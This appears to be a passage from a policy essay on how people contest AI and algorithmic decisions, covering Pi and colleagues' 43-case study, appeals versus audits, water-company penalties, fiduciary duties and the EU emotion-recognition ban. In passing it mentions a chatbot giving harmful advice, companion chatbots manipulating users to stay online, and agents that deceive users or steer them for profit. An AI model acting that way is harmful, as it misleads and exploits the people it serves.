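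*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes two institutions that returned to human judgment within days. In December 2020 a Stanford hospital's algorithm left frontline doctors in training out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccines. After they protested, managers apologized and allocated the doses themselves. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of British A-level grades, the exam results that decide university places, and the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments. The replacement had faults of its own. In England the share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% the year before to 38%, so universities had far more qualified applicants than they expected.

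Both institutions still had people who could do the job. NEDA, an American eating disorder charity, dismissed its helpline staff and in 2023 had to shut down its chatbot, Tessa, for giving harmful advice. That left people looking for help with neither the helpline staff nor the chatbot.

A human service can also get worse while it stays open. Suppose a benefits office costs $500,000 a year to staff. If it handles 50,000 cases a year, each costs $10. If most people move to the AI and only 1,000 cases remain, each costs $500. A manager under pressure will cut staff, waiting times will grow, and more people will give up on the office. Those who remain may be the people who most need human help, such as claimants who can't read well.

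The remaining staff may lose skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they began using it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop.

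An agency could slow this decay by sending a random 2% of ordinary cases to its human staff, which would keep them in practice and let the agency compare their decisions with the computer's. It would also need to publish waiting times for both routes, because a human alternative that takes three months is no use to someone who can't pay this month's rent.

### Complaints that can change a decision

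A person can complain effectively only if she knows about the decision and the reasons for it, gets an answer by a deadline, and reaches someone with the power to reverse the decision. Michigan allowed appeals but sent its questions to accounts that people no longer opened. Houston teachers knew the scores an algorithm gave their work, but they couldn't check them because the school district treated the formula as a trade secret. They sued in 2014, and in 2017 the district agreed not to fire teachers over scores they couldn't challenge.

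Most of this duty falls on the institution that makes the decision, although it often needs the provider's records to explain what happened. The EU AI Act requires institutions to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or helps make decisions about them, but Digital Policy Alert notes that amendments in 2026 added a grace period for this requirement.

Consulting people as a group can catch mistakes before anyone suffers from them. Before Missouri began using a new algorithm to decide who could get certain care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, it published the algorithm. Legal aid groups and a formal audit found systematic errors, and the state delayed the launch. It switched to the new algorithm by October 2024, and fewer people lost coverage than initially projected. A claimant acting alone could hardly have tested the algorithm on thousands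 of cases.

### How 43 disputes over AI went

The Missouri case is one of 43 that Pi and colleagues analyzed. They found 87 candidates by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit," "petition" and "strike," and adding cases from news reports and two earlier studies. They kept cases in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable institution, and stopped adding cases when they were no longer learning anything new from them. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half.

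The challenges came from people harmed by a system, public-interest organizations, workers' and professional groups, and regulators, which sometimes lacked the power to enforce their decisions. Some objected to a particular output, such as a chatbot's bad advice. Others objected to the system's design, its use in a setting such as policing, the institution's conduct, or the data centers that AI needs. They complained directly, went to regulators, protested, and sued, often moving from one method to another.

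The institutions usually resisted, in six ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | A NEDA executive accused a user of making up complaints about Tessa |
| Limit who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it |
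| Defend the system | Arkansas called an algorithm that cut many disabled people's home care "much more objective" than human judgment |
| Keep information secret | Idaho called its formula for Medicaid budgets a trade secret |
| Concede slowly | Amazon appealed a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and kept up the monitoring |

Challenges were more successful when the harm was concrete and clearly traceable to someone, people formed coalitions, the institution had an affordable alternative, a court or regulator could enforce the result, and the challengers described the problem well. Pi and colleagues found that strength in one of these areas could not make up for weakness in another. The Stanford and A-level cases had obvious victims and an easy replacement, and each ended within the year. Google employees who opposed a cloud contract with Israel's government got plenty of publicity,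 but the contract barred Google from withdrawing.

In Idaho, disabled people sued in 2012 over cuts to their Medicaid budgets. When the state refused to reveal the formula, they argued that it had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. This argument did not require them to prove the formula wrong. A 2017 settlement required a new system and better appeals. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays. By 2026 the work was still incomplete and had taken longer than reaching the settlement.

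In Pi and colleagues' case table, 16 of the 43 disputes led an institution to abandon a system at least in part, and only seven brought people compensation or restored what they had lost. The cases had all attracted public attention and exclude people who gave up after an unanswered letter, so these counts aren't success rates. The researchers also drew the five factors from the same cases the factors explain, and nobody has yet tested them on new ones.

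### Why appeals need audits beside them

Even a fair appeals process corrects few mistakes if few people use it. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 5% of them are wrong. Of the 5,000 people wronged, 10% appeal, and 60% of those win. The agency corrects 300 mistakes and leaves 4,700 in place.

A simpler form, free legal help or a clearer letter might get more people to appeal. The next table changes only that number.

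| Share of wronged people who appeal | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 4,700 |
| 30% | 900 | 4,100 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Tripling the number of appeals would help 600 more people and is well worth doing, but more than four-fifths of the mistakes would remain. If the agency counted only successful appeals as mistakes, it would put its error rate at 0.3%.

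An audit can find mistakes that nobody has reported. If independent reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen decisions without seeing the computer's answers, they would find about 50 mistakes and could estimate the error rate at roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. Correcting those mistakes would directly help only about 50 people, but reviewers could also look for a shared cause. If one formula caused 72% of the 5,000 mistakes, as averaging did among Michigan's early reversals, the agency could find and recheck those 3,600 cases even if nobody appealed.

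Audits can't replace appeals, because a reviewer with a file may not know that the claimant's employer entered the wrong dates. The claimant does.

### What water companies owe households

Regulators of monopolies have long dealt with customers who can't leave. A household in England can't choose another water company, and building a second set of pipes would be wasteful. Limiting the price alone could make the service worse. *Quality of Service*, a guide for regulators from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, warns that rules that reward a company for cutting costs can also reward it for cutting quality. Regulators therefore set a standard of service, measure whether the company meets it, and penalize the company if it doesn't.

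The penalty substitutes for the revenue a company would lose if dissatisfied customers could leave. *Service Quality in Regulated Network Industries* (Waddams Price, Brigham and Fitzgerald, 2008) sets out the theory that a company improves its service until the next improvement costs as much as the penalty and lost revenue it would avoid. Suppose fixing low water pressure costs £40 per household, and the penalty for not fixing it is £25. If customers could leave and the company would lose £20 on each, the repair would be worthwhile because it would avoid a £45 loss. If they can't leave, the company saves £15 per household by paying the penalty instead.

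Until July 2025, a water company in England owed a household £25 for low pressure, at most once a year. It now owes £50, up to five times a year. According to the UK Government's *Customers to receive up to £2000 for water service failures*, a company also owes £50 for missing an appointment and up to £2,000 when sewage floods a home. The company must credit the money automatically, even if the customer doesn't complain, and owes another £40 if it fails to. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, explains that severe weather can excuse some failures.

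The scheme also shows that a minimum standard can fail to protect customers if its payments lose value or the regulator can't enforce it. Ofwat's *Guaranteed Standards Scheme* (2018) recommended automatic payments seven years before the government announced them. The payment rates had not risen for 25 years, so inflation had eroded their value, but they will now rise with prices. In July 2025 Reed (2025), then the environment secretary, told Parliament that an independent review had found the system was failing customers, the environment and investors. The government announced that it would abolish Ofwat, and a statement published by UK Parliament blamed four regulators with "contradictory and competing priorities."

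### A safety floor for AI

A safety floor for AI would require a provider to test a system for the harms likely in its intended use, meet a minimum standard before launch, and keep checking afterward. This would protect everyone, whatever settings they chose. If a company fixed a dangerous fault in the app it sells to adults, who can shop around, it would also have to fix the version for schools. An institution would also have to test the system in the setting where it is used, since a sepsis alert that works in one hospital may do badly in another.

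Automatic payments would work better for delays than for wrong refusals, because delays are easier to measure. If a Medicare contractor owed a patient $50 for each day past a three-day deadline, the patient whose request went unanswered for 83 days would have received $4,000. A meter can detect low water pressure but not a wrong refusal. Someone has to review the case first, so automatic compensation for bad decisions depends on audits.

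The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to such a floor. They cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education and public benefits, and require providers to manage risks, test for accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law postponed most of them to December 2, 2027, and gave some systems for public authorities until August 2030. Companies had a fair complaint, since the technical standards they needed to show compliance weren't ready. But people who depend on those authorities, and who are often the least able to leave, will wait longest for the protection.

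### Duties of loyalty

A hospital's chatbot could pass every safety test and still steer patients toward the treatments that earn the hospital most. Minimum safety standards don't settle whose interests a system should serve. That is the purpose of a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for someone who has to trust you. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes such a duty for conversational agents and compares the user to a patient who can't check a diagnosis herself. The doctor knows much more than she does and could exploit this, so the law requires him to act in her interest.

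*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies four duties to the developers of AI assistants: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The duty of loyalty forbids a developer to put its own interests, or those of a third party, above the user's. The duty of care requires competent and informed judgment. Loyalty would rule out a companion chatbot that hints it has one more thing to say to keep people online. Candour would probably have required Microsoft to mention its cheaper plan in the emails announcing higher prices.

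The law of human agents, such as brokers, assumes that an agent may be tempted to serve itself. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that an AI agent may deceive or manipulate the user even without such self-interest. A duty of loyalty should therefore bind the company behind the agent, because the company profits when the user stays longer or buys more.

Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) objected to an earlier proposal that social media companies owe loyalty to their users. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a company that makes money by holding people's attention may be unable to serve its users loyally without changing its business. A legislature could give users' interests priority, but it would then be deciding which business models companies may use. A legislature that didn't want to go that far could ban particular conflicts of interest, which would be easier to enforce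 than a general promise of loyalty.

A duty of loyalty to the user also does little for people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Software that reviews claims for an insurer could serve the insurer's interests and still harm the patient. To protect her, the institution would have to owe the duty to the people it makes decisions about.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

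Some uses may be unacceptable even with good tests and appeals. Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers job applicants, contractors and trainees as well as employees, and education at every age. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include it (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*).

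The ban applies only when a system works from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, give examples of what the ban covers and what it does not.

| Banned | Outside the ban |
|---|---|
| A school requires pupils to use a language app that infers emotions | A learner uses such an app on her own |
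| A call center tracks its employees' anger | A call center tracks its customers' anger |
| Exam software detects a student's anxiety | Exam software follows a student's eyes to catch cheating |
| A system infers emotions from how someone types | A system infers emotions from the text alone |
| An employer looks for signs of burnout | An employer detects a driver's fatigue |

The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers certified devices for treatment and tools that help autistic employees or students, but not general checks on staff well-being. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, so a factory could monitor the concentration of someone handling dangerous chemicals but could not use the results to judge her performance. Preventing theft doesn't count as a safety reason.

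*Recital 44* in the Act's preamble justifies the ban partly on the grounds that the science is weak. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so the systems are unreliable and may discriminate. The recital also cites "the imbalance of power in the context of work or education." Some commentators worry that the scientific objection would disappear if the technology became accurate. *Teaching without emotions*, a commentary on the ban in education, argues that the main reason is unequal power, which would remain even then.

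The language app is the same software whether a learner picks it herself or her school requires it, but only the first learner can stop using it without risking her education. A perfectly accurate system might give an employee more reason to object, because her boss would know that she was bored. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a Hungarian regulator using similar reasoning in 2022, before the ban existed. The regulator ordered Budapest Bank to stop analyzing emotions in recorded calls, and stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinates.

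The EU AI Act's ban on inferring employees' emotions from biometric data can be hard to apply. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* describes call centers where one program monitors both sides of a conversation. The employer may analyze the customer's voice for emotion, under the rules for high-risk systems, but not the employee's. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a program that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions, or one that predicts from an employee's face whether she intends to resign. An employer could also search staff emails for angry words and learn much the same thing without biometric data.

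A ban also needs enforcement. San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but a 2024 lawsuit alleged that officers got around the ban by having others run the searches. Voters also loosened the city's oversight of police technology in 2024.

Some bans protect people who never used the system. Starting December 2, 2026, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that readily produce such images because they lack adequate safeguards. The people in these images had no account to close, and a better off switch or a human alternative could not have helped them.

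### Cost, paternalism and large firms

All of these obligations cost money that an agency could otherwise spend on benefits or a hospital on nurses. Providing a human alternative to every automatic film recommendation would not be worth the cost. The case for spending is strongest when a mistake would do serious harm and people can't leave, and some protections are cheap even in those cases. If reviewing one decision costs $100, the audit of 1,000 decisions would cost $100,000, or $1 for each decision the agency makes. Michigan saved money by using a computer to detect fraud, but the refunds and settlement later came to about $40 million. A small office whose mistakes are minor and easy to reverse could reasonably do less.

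The objection that these obligations are paternalistic is stronger against some than others. Off switches, human alternatives and better appeals give people more choice, so they override nobody's judgment. A minimum safety standard removes an option, since someone might accept a riskier product for a lower price. But pupils and benefits claimants are not offered that choice, because someone else picks the system and may keep the savings.

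Bans deserve the most suspicion because they take options away even from people who want them. EU law bars an employer from giving an emotion-reading system to an employee who would welcome an early warning of burnout, even if she sincerely agrees to it. The ban is meant to protect colleagues who would feel unable to refuse, and she can still use her own app outside work. The same argument would be much weaker as a reason to ban a companion app that an adult chose and can delete. China's rules on companion apps led some companies to remove characters that adults wanted to keep.

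Rules can also favor large firms. If testing a product costs $300,000, a company with three million users pays 10 cents per user, while one with 3,000 users pays $100. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within a week of the GDPR taking effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised the suppliers' market concentration by 17%. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising. A careless safety rule that reduced the number of suppliers could weaken exit for people who can leave, because they would have fewer alternatives.

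The EU's 2026 amendments try to limit this problem. Cooley reports that they extend simpler paperwork to somewhat larger companies and give small firms priority in a program for trying out AI under a regulator's supervision. Lighter paperwork for small suppliers makes sense, but they should meet the same safety standard as others, because a wrong refusal hurts a patient just as much whoever wrote the software. To help them meet it, governments could publish shared tests or pay for some of the testing. Governments could also put more of the duty on the institution that buys the system. A state benefits agency is large even if its supplier has 12 employees, and the claimant can't leave the agency.
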